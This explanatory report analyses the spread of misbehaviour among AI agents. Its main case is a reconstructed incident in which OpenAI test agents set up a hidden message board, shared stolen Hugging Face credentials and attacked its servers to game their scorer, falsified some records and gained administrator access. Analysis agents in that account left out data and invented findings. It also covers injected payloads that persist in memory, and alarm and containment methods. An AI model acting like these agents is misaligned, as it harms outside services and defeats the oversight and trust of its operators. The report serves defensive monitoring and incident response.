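| Three hours later | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages, not counting files |
| Six hours after the first message | 76 agents have posted 1,953 messages |
| 10 July, 09:40 | An agent posts working Hugging Face credentials |
| 11 July, 04:40 | An agent gets a Hugging Face server to disclose its files |
| 11 July, afternoon | Over 90% of agents on the board have joined the attack |
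| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop running at once |

The number of agents posting doubled about every half hour for the first three hours. Growth then slowed, and at the pace of the next three hours, doubling would have taken nearly six.

Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent took part, although some may have done so only briefly. The share of all agents on the board, 700 of 1,200 or 58 per cent, understates how readily they joined because some had stopped running before the attack began.

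### Why the joining curve is not a pure contagion curve

Some of the growth occurred because OpenAI launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of these agents joined the board. In a model fitted to the total, the jump would look like faster transmission, although it came from a rise in the number of susceptible agents.

Agents also reached the board by the same route. An agent stuck on an impossible task would look for another way to pass, try Artifactory and come across the directory names, without another agent directing it there. OpenAI reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that had been solved. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. OpenAI launched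 at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6 per cent of them. Their tasks and budgets probably explain much of why these particular agents took part.

The agents also shared a tendency to use improvised channels. About 95 per cent of those involved ran on one internal research model. During that model's training, agents had used an earlier message board on Artifactory, and OpenAI found that the training had rewarded such behaviour. Replacing Artifactory on 6 July erased the old messages, but agents built a new board two days later. Because the tendency came from training, a graph of the agents' contacts in July would not show how they acquired it.

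The transcripts sometimes show whether agents copied a practice or invented it separately. On the evening of 9 July, one agent created a directory to serve as its personal mailbox, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created its own mailbox, and its reasoning indicates that it thought it was introducing a new convention. A later agent inspected another agent's mailbox and then explicitly decided to copy it. An analysis based only on the order of events would have linked all three cases.

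The case for contagion is stronger for the attack. Only about 20 per cent of agents on the board were involved before one of them confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. Participation then climbed within hours, and new arrivals joined quickly. Wijk and colleagues had a language model tag the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Reason (agents could have several) | Agents |
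|---|---|
| Information about how the test was scored, or access to the scorer | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier runs | 89 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these tags carefully. If the tags are roughly right, most agents already had a motive from their task and got the credentials and the method from the board. This resembles a broadcast to agents with similar goals. Because the agents all read the same board, it is hard to tell from the data whether one message was enough for an agent to join or whether agents needed to see others join first.

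The data also lack a comparison group. OpenAI selected nearly all the transcripts because they mentioned the board or showed signs of the intrusion, so the data cannot show how often similar agents attacked Hugging Face without having seen the board. To estimate the board's effect, an investigator would need transcripts from matched agents that never found it.

The end of the curve is also hard to interpret. The eleven agents that a language model ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped by early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process shut down many agents at about 01:30. If so, a model with recovery would wrongly count the shutdown as agents losing interest.

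### Tracing a coordinating agent

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent with the same task and a much larger budget found the board. PHASEONE10841 sent it notes on the work so far, and the second agent began assigning tasks to other agents, which often passed parts of them on. Wijk and colleagues examined the assignments for 30 randomly chosen runs and found that nine runs had received at least one that traced back to the second agent.

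That is 30 per cent, but with a sample of 30 the true share could be from about 15 to 49 per cent. If the sample represents all 1,200 agents, the coordinator's assignments reached between roughly 180 and 590 of them. Receiving an assignment is exposure, and the figure does not measure how many agents carried theirs out.

It also does not make the coordinator the source of the attack. The coordinator sent perhaps 20 per cent of all assignments on 9 July but only about 5 per cent by 11 July, when other agents were directing most of the work against Hugging Face. The source depends on what the investigator chooses to track. PHASEONE10841 first asked the board for Hugging Face credentials on 9 July. A different agent found them the next day. It also discovered how to make the server disclose files. Another agent then set up a place on the board to organise the attack. A source-detection program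 that assumes a single payload would have to select one of these agents as the source.

Old posts could also revive an idea. On the morning of 9 July, agents spread a technique for learning about the scorer, but it then largely died out. It returned after the coordinator read the early reports and assigned other agents to continue the work.

### What the records left out

The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. These turned out to contain only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. From a larger set of about 1,300, the investigators learned that agents had falsified some records, and they could trace large joint projects for the first time.

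To test this larger set, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched for the action that had written each one. They found it for 93 and could attribute six more to an agent in the set. They concluded that these agents produced well over 95 per cent of the board's activity and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90 per cent of it. The first conclusion is slightly too strong, because 99 successes in 100 are compatible with a true share just under 95 per cent. The test also began with messages that agents had written, so it provides little evidence about missing reads.

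Agents had also used another board on Artifactory several hours before the main one, and some exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the unsanctioned communication on Artifactory. But when its staff contained the incident on 20 July, they disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. Some of these may date from after the period Wijk and colleagues studied.

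The transcripts recorded only approximate start and end times, so the investigators estimated the time of each action from moments when an agent had seen a clock. In about 139,000 checks against known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent of estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. The checks came mostly from stretches with many known times, so estimates elsewhere may be less accurate. The estimates are good enough to plot how many agents joined the attack each hour, but not to establish who influenced whom in the busiest hour, when 100 agents joined, an average of one every 36 seconds.

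At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained records that agents had partly falsified. The cases found were small tests and easy to spot, but the search missed some known examples, and more skilful falsification might leave no trace in a transcript. The copy of the board is not a fully reliable check on the transcripts either, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory.

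Finally, the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. One of these agents left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues checked what they could by hand, but say they cannot rule out that the model misled them.

### Where OpenAI's account differs

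| Point | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the July board | About 23:00 on 8 July | 16:01 on 8 July |
| Credentials found on 10 July | Two | 14 |
| Main purpose of the attack | Learning how the scorer worked | Finding solutions |
| Falsified records | Present in the transcripts examined | No observed attempt affected the logs that graders and monitors see |

The two start times probably differ because the accounts used different criteria. PHASEONE10841 had learned to create directories about seven hours before it posted its request for help, so OpenAI may have dated the board from one of the agent's test directories. Without this explanation, an investigator comparing the accounts could mistake the earlier time for evidence of another source.

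The difference over purpose is partly a matter of emphasis, because OpenAI's summary of its findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), also describes agents that already had the answer and continued because of what they believed about the scorer. The disagreement over falsified records matters more for tracing. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use different logs from the transcripts it gave the investigators, but this isn't clear from either report.

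### What could have worked in real time

Neither report tests whether graph-based detection would have caught the spread in time. The recorded times suggest that some steps could have caught it in time, but this inference relies on hindsight.

Comparing the intended communication graph with the observed one would probably have detected the message board earliest. These agents were not supposed to communicate, so a directory created by one and read by another was a violation, whatever its name. According to OpenAI's records, the first such directory appeared about 60 hours before the Hugging Face server disclosed its files. A single directory might have been a harmless test, so an operator might have waited until ten agents had posted. If early growth was exponential, the tenth agent posted about an hour and three-quarters after the first message.

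A search for the payload, the Hugging Face credentials, could have come next. The credentials were on the board for 19 hours before the server disclosed anything, and software can recognise many kinds of credential by their format. Tracking the share of agents working on Hugging Face would have given less warning. That share rose sharply from about 06:00 on 11 July, after the first disclosure but ten hours before agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

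Working out which agents had influenced which others would have come too late. The investigators needed reconstructed times, nearly complete transcripts and about $400,000 of computing to do it even in part.

OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible given how openly the agents discussed their plans, but nobody outside the company has reported testing it, and OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident.

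Detection also depended on people recognising what they saw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs. On 27 June, after a security alert, staff traced unusual network activity to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later, heavy agent activity brought Artifactory down. The leaders handling that incident did not know about the board, although another team had seen an agent using a message board in late May.

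## Raising the alarm, responding and checking that it worked

Signs of an outbreak, like those OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face attack, may each seem too minor to justify a response. An alarm rule adds them up over time and sets in advance the total at which somebody has to act.

### The cumulative-sum rule

Factory inspectors have used the cumulative-sum rule since the 1950s to notice small, lasting changes. Let $x_t$ be the number of anomaly flags in hour $t$. The operator chooses an allowance $k$, which lies between the normal hourly rate and the rate expected in an outbreak, starts with $S_0 = 0$ and computes every hour

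$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k).$$

The alarm goes off when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. Quiet hours lower the sum, but never below zero, so a long quiet period cannot offset a later outbreak.

Suppose a monitor normally raises two false flags an hour, and the operator wants to notice if the rate doubles to four. If flags arrive independently, the best allowance is $(4-2)/\ln(4/2) \approx 2.9$, here rounded to 3. With $h = 5$, one run might look like this:

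| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 (alarm) |

No single hour was remarkable, since five or more flags occur about once every 19 hours in normal operation. The threshold determines how long the operator waits and how often the alarm is false:

| Threshold $h$ | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after the rate doubles |
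|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 5 | 188 hours | 5.2 hours |
| 7 | 894 hours | 7.2 hours |

Raising the threshold by two adds about two hours of delay but makes false alarms about five times rarer. A rule that is applied to each hour separately and requires seven flags gives a false alarm every 221 hours, about as often as $h = 5$, but takes 9 hours to detect the change.

These figures assume a known and steady normal rate. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies*, a guide for agent operators, warns that anomaly detection without a baseline produces too many false positives or missed detections. It recommends collecting message rates, error rates for each pair of agents and changes in the communication graph during normal operation. The baseline should also be adjusted for the number of active agents, because launching a second batch of agents can double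 the flags without any outbreak.

The operator can raise the alarm faster by using the interaction graph to count only flags on agents that had recently read something from another flagged agent. If a tenth of false flags meet this condition, the normal rate drops to 0.2 an hour. If all of the outbreak's two extra flags an hour also meet it, the outbreak raises the rate elevenfold instead of doubling it. An alarm triggered by three such flags in one hour would then go off falsely about once in 36 days and detect the outbreak in 2.7 hours on average, compared with 7.2 hours for the cumulative sum with a similar false-alarm rate. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the monitor may fail to flag the agent that wrote what the others read, and false flags tend to cluster among agents that share a prompt.

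### What a delay costs

While an outbreak grows exponentially with doubling time $T$, a delay of $d$ multiplies the number of infected agents by $2^{d/T}$. Choosing $h = 7$ instead of $h = 3$ delays the alarm by 3.9 hours. If infections double every seven hours, that delay leads to about 1.5 times as many infected agents. If they doubled every half hour, as the number of agents posting on OpenAI's board did at first, it would lead to more than 200 times as many, if enough agents were left to infect. An outbreak that fast would trigger the alarm sooner than the table suggests, but hourly counts would still be too coarse.

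A delay in responding does less harm when agents seldom meet. If every agent meets one other agent every six hours, the number infected can at most double in that time, however persuasive the payload is. In a chain where each agent reads only the previous agent's output, each step adds at most one infection. *From Spark to Fire* measured how much erroneous material accumulated in a staged workflow before it was corrected. The total was 1.0 polluted rounds for a correction at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6, which is closer to linear than exponential growth. These figures don't measure how difficult the correction was.

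An operator who is unsure whether an alarm is real can therefore gain time by making agents read each other less often. In the example from the first section, the infection rate was 0.3 per hour and the recovery rate was 0.2. Halving contact would lower the infection rate to 0.15, below the recovery rate, so the outbreak would shrink during the investigation. Making agents check a message board less often gains less time, because one visit can expose an agent to everything posted since its last visit.

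### Choosing a response

Let $C$ be the harm from isolating a clean agent and $L$ the harm from leaving an infected one connected. If $p$ is the agent's probability of infection, isolating it is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}.$$

If leaving an infected agent connected is nine times as harmful as isolating a clean one, the operator should isolate any agent that is more than 10 per cent likely to be infected. Holding an agent's messages for a quick inspection does less harm if the agent is clean, so it is worth doing at a lower probability.

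| Response | What it stops | What it leaves | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating an agent | Its messages and new files | Its old files and the agents it infected | All of its work, and that of agents that depend on it |
| Cutting an edge | One direct route | Routes through other agents or files | One working link |
| Withdrawing a file | New infections from that file | Copies, edited versions and memories of it | Tasks that need the file |
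| Cleaning a memory | The payload's return in later sessions | Copies held by other agents | Useful notes, if the operator deletes too much |
| Warning all agents | Adoption by agents that heed the warning | Agents that ignore it | Legitimate requests that resemble the payload |

Suppose A and B are infected in the six-agent network, and each message has a 20 per cent chance of infecting its reader. Cutting the edge from B to D lowers D's risk from as much as 72 per cent to at most 16 per cent, with the remaining risk coming through C. This interrupts only five messages but doesn't protect C. Isolating both A and B would also protect C, but would leave C with no input. INFA-Guard's repair step avoids such disruption by cleaning infected agents' replies instead of cutting their edges.

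Warnings work somewhat like vaccination. Jenkins's *Critical Mass* defines a reproduction number for compromised agents, proposes responses modelled on vaccination and tests them in simulations. In the simplest version, where agents mix at random and a warning makes a share $v$ of them immune, the reproduction number falls to $R_0(1-v)$. If $R_0 = 1.5$, immunising just over a third of the agents would bring it below 1, and the outbreak would shrink.

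How the operator delivers the warning probably matters. The warning paragraph that stopped Papadopoulos and colleagues' action payloads was part of each agent's standing instructions. A warning that agents only pass to each other may work less well, and a warning that quotes the payload also exposes the agents that read it to the payload.

### Files and memories that outlast the agents

Shutting down infected agents does not stop their files from infecting others. Suppose an infected agent infects, on average, 0.5 others through messages and 1.2 through files it has written, so $R$ is 1.7. If the operator removes every infected agent before it can send a message but leaves the files in circulation, $R$ is still 1.2 and the outbreak keeps growing. If the operator leaves the agents running but withdraws 60 per cent of the infected files in time, $R$ falls to 0.98. Doing both lowers it to 0.48.

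Because a few files can cause most of the spread, the operator should start with the infected files opened by the most agents. Finding the rest is a larger job. In each of the larger simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 30 assistants wrote between 441 and 658 files, an average of 15 to 22 each. The search also has to cover copies and later versions in which another agent has reworded the payload.

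Withdrawing a file doesn't remove what agents have already saved from it to memory. In an example from *MemHarmBench* (2026), a test of instructions that persist between sessions, an imported note contains an instruction to use a different recipient for expense summaries. An agent saves this as a default rule. In a later session, after the note is gone, the agent completes the summary correctly but addresses it to the wrong company.

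Some agents also run tasks while nobody is using them. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) describes agents with two files in which a payload can persist. The software inserts the first, a memory file, into the agent's instructions at every new session. By default, it also runs the agent every 30 minutes to carry out the tasks listed in the second file. If an operator cleaned only the memory file, a payload in the task list could still run 48 times a day.

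Memory systems differ in how readily they retain a payload. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tested five of them on 155 tasks spread over several sessions and found that poisoning was substantially more successful on some than on others. Operators should therefore test a cleaning procedure on the memory system they use. They can restart a cleaned agent in a sandbox, give it a task that would have triggered the payload before cleaning, and observe what the agent does.

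The operator should first copy the logs and memories as evidence, then block the infected files, and only then clean and restart the agents, because agents restarted before the block could read the files again.

### Blocking false claims between agents

*From Spark to Fire* combines a model of spread with a defence that acts on messages. In the model, $a_{ij}$ is 1 if agent $j$'s output enters agent $i$'s context and 0 otherwise, and $s_i(t)$ is the probability that $i$ has adopted a particular falsehood by round $t$. Then

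$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \big(1-s_i(t)\big)\Big[1-\prod_j\big(1-\beta a_{ij}s_j(t)\big)\Big],$$

where $\beta$ is the chance that an agent passes the falsehood on and $\delta$ the chance that an agent drops it. While few agents are infected, the model predicts growth if

$$\mathcal{R} \approx \frac{\beta\,\rho(A)}{\delta} > 1.$$

Here $\rho(A)$, the spectral radius of the graph, is the factor by which the number of routes grows with each step. If six agents all read each other, $\rho(A)$ is 5. The researchers fitted $\beta = 0.37$ and $\delta = 0.025$ for groups without a central agent, which would give $\mathcal{R} = 74$ for these six agents.

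A low $\mathcal{R}$ does not rule out wide spread. In the six-agent example network, no route returns to an agent it has left, so $\rho(A)$ and $\mathcal{R}$ are both zero, yet a payload that starts at agent A can reach every other agent. The same holds for any one-way workflow. For teams with a central agent, the fitted $\delta$ was zero, which makes the ratio meaningless. The researchers call $\mathcal{R}$ a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

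In their experiments with two frameworks that route messages through a central agent, a falsehood planted in that agent infected every agent, while one planted in an ordinary worker infected only 10 to 16 per cent of them.

The defence is a governance layer that intercepts every message before its recipients see it. A language model splits the message into individual claims, and the layer compares each one with a record of confirmed claims and their origins. A claim passes if it follows from the record. If any claim contradicts the record, the layer returns the message to its writer for rewriting, along with the conflicting evidence. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the layer drops the claim.

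Three modes differ in how they treat claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts. The fast mode forwards them with a label. The balanced mode verifies those from influential agents, and the strict mode verifies them all. The researchers tested the layer in three frameworks, under three ways of presenting a false claim:

| Defence | Final output free of the falsehood | Free of it and usable | Tokens per safe, usable output |
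|---|---|---|---|
| Agents check their own work | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Governance layer, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Governance layer, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Governance layer, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| Filter on whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Checks on who may pass work to whom | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

The last two defences often stopped the falsehood but usually left the work unfinished. The protection rate of "at least 89%" of runs in the paper's summary is an average. In one framework, the fast mode protected only 58 per cent of runs when the falsehood was presented as company policy. When it was presented as an urgent security fix, the balanced and strict modes both protected 77 per cent, so the additional verification did not help.

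The researchers also removed parts of the layer one at a time. Without blocking and rewriting, the layer protected 3.1 per cent of runs, compared with 2.2 per cent with no defence, although it used more tokens than any other reduced version. An accurate detector is therefore of little use if the system does not act on its findings.

The layer checked claims against a knowledge base the researchers had built, and an operator may not have one that covers the falsehood. An instruction such as "copy this note" is neither true nor false, so the fast mode might forward it with only a label. Because the main results all come from runs with a planted falsehood, they don't show how often the layer obstructs correct work.

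### An address that came back after 46 hours

An attack can also appear to be over while its material remains in the system. In September 2026 the agent developer Emergence AI released an experiment called Emergence World 2. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes it, and Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) gives the fullest account. The researchers created eight simulated towns, each with ten agents that had more than 120 tools, a shared notice board and long-term memory. In seven towns, all the agents ran on the same language model, while the eighth mixed several.

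Inc. Russia reports that most towns ran for 16 days, but that the one on Grok 4.3 died out on day four. Between days four and seven, the researchers sent three waves of messages that promised free credits. The first two waves linked to a malicious page, and the third contained the instructions themselves. Agents in all seven remaining towns recognised the attack and warned others, but some followed the instructions anyway.

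According to Qubit, an agent in the town that ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash identified the attack within minutes but later adopted its style to get money out of other agents. In the Mistral town, three agents saved the attacker's code in their long-term notes as useful documentation. No town removed the attack's traces afterwards.

About 46 hours after the campaign ended, an agent in the Gemini town tried to open the attacker's page again, but the page had gone offline. Qubit reports that the agent took the address from an old message, whereas Techno-Science says the agents remembered it. If Qubit is right, cleaning the memory files would not have prevented the attempt. As Techno-Science notes, a check immediately after the attack could have made the problem look solved.

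Publishing a correction did not stop agents from treating a false claim as true either. On the tenth day, a forged memo announced that humans planned to shut the towns down. An agent in the DeepSeek town published a rebuttal 2 hours and 45 minutes later. Over the next five days, agents there still referred to the shutdown as a real threat in more than 500 queries, including 56 by the agent that had published the rebuttal.

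Each town ran only once, so the experiment shows that such a relapse can happen but not how often. Emergence AI concludes that the surrounding system should block dangerous actions whatever the agents think of them. That fits the results, although the company sells services built on this principle.

### How long to keep watching

The 46 hours are one observation, so they show that two days can be too short but set no upper limit. The number of chances the payload has had to return is a better guide. Suppose agents wake every 30 minutes, and a remaining copy has a 1 per cent chance of causing a visible action at each wake. The copy would have a 38 per cent chance of staying hidden for two full days. An operator would have to watch for 298 wakes, or just over six days, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

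This assumes that a payload is equally likely to act each time an agent wakes. A payload that acts only when an agent writes its monthly report has one chance a month, so the operator should watch through at least one full cycle of any task that could trigger it. The count should restart whenever a new case appears or somebody restores an old backup or message archive.

Spread slows when few clean agents are left, as in the *Share-Borne AI Virus* simulations, so a fall in new infections does not by itself show that the response worked. If several similar teams are affected, the operator can apply the response to a random half of them first and compare new infections per clean agent between the two halves, since that rate does not fall just because fewer clean agents remain. If only one team is affected, the operator can compare the outcome with a forecast made before the response, but an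 error in the forecast would look like an effect of the response.

### Judging a detector

Suppose researchers test a detector on 500 agents, and it raises the alarm when 15 are infected. It then isolates 30 agents, 12 of which are infected. In a separate 20-day run without an outbreak, the detector raises four false alarms.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share infected at the alarm | 15 of 500, or 3% |
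| Infected agents missed | 3 of 15, or 20% |
| Clean agents isolated | 18 of 485, or 3.7% |
| False alarms per day | 0.2 |

A detector can do well on any one of these measures by doing badly on others. For example, it could avoid missing infected agents by isolating every agent, or avoid false alarms by never raising an alarm. Four false alarms are also too few to estimate the rate precisely, since they are consistent with a true rate anywhere between 0.05 and 0.5 per day.

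The results should be compared with those of simpler methods that inspect the same number of agents. Checking 30 agents at random would find 0.9 infected ones on average. A monitor that flags 80 per cent of infected agents and 5 per cent of clean ones would flag about 36 agents, and checking 30 of those would find about ten infected ones. The graph therefore contributed only about two of the 12 infected agents found, a difference that could easily be luck in a single outbreak.

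Researchers should repeat the test with parts of the contact data removed. With complete data, the alarm that counted flags on agents linked to other flagged agents took 2.7 hours to go off. If half of those links are missing, the same rule takes 10 hours, which is longer than the cumulative sum that ignores the graph takes. Lowering the threshold from three flags to two cuts the delay to 3.3 hours, but causes a false alarm about every 9 days instead of every 270. The cumulative sum with $h = 5$ is still worse, taking 5.2 hours and giving a false alarm about every 8 days. An operator with incomplete logs should adjust the threshold before concluding that the graph no longer helps.

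Several signs suggest that an evaluation will not hold up in practice:

- The researchers chose the alarm threshold on the same runs from which they report results.
- Infected agents are common in the test, and the researchers report no false-alarm rate.
- The only result is how often an attack failed. A defence that halts all work does well on this measure.
- The test payloads are slight variations on those used in training.
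- The same language model raises the flags and decides afterwards which agents were infected, so its mistakes count as successes.
- Researchers simulate missing data only by deleting random messages, when the gaps in real logs usually cover whole teams or channels.
- Hundreds of agents from one outbreak count as hundreds of independent tests.
- Observation ends when the attacker stops, so nobody would have seen the agent in the Gemini town return to the page.
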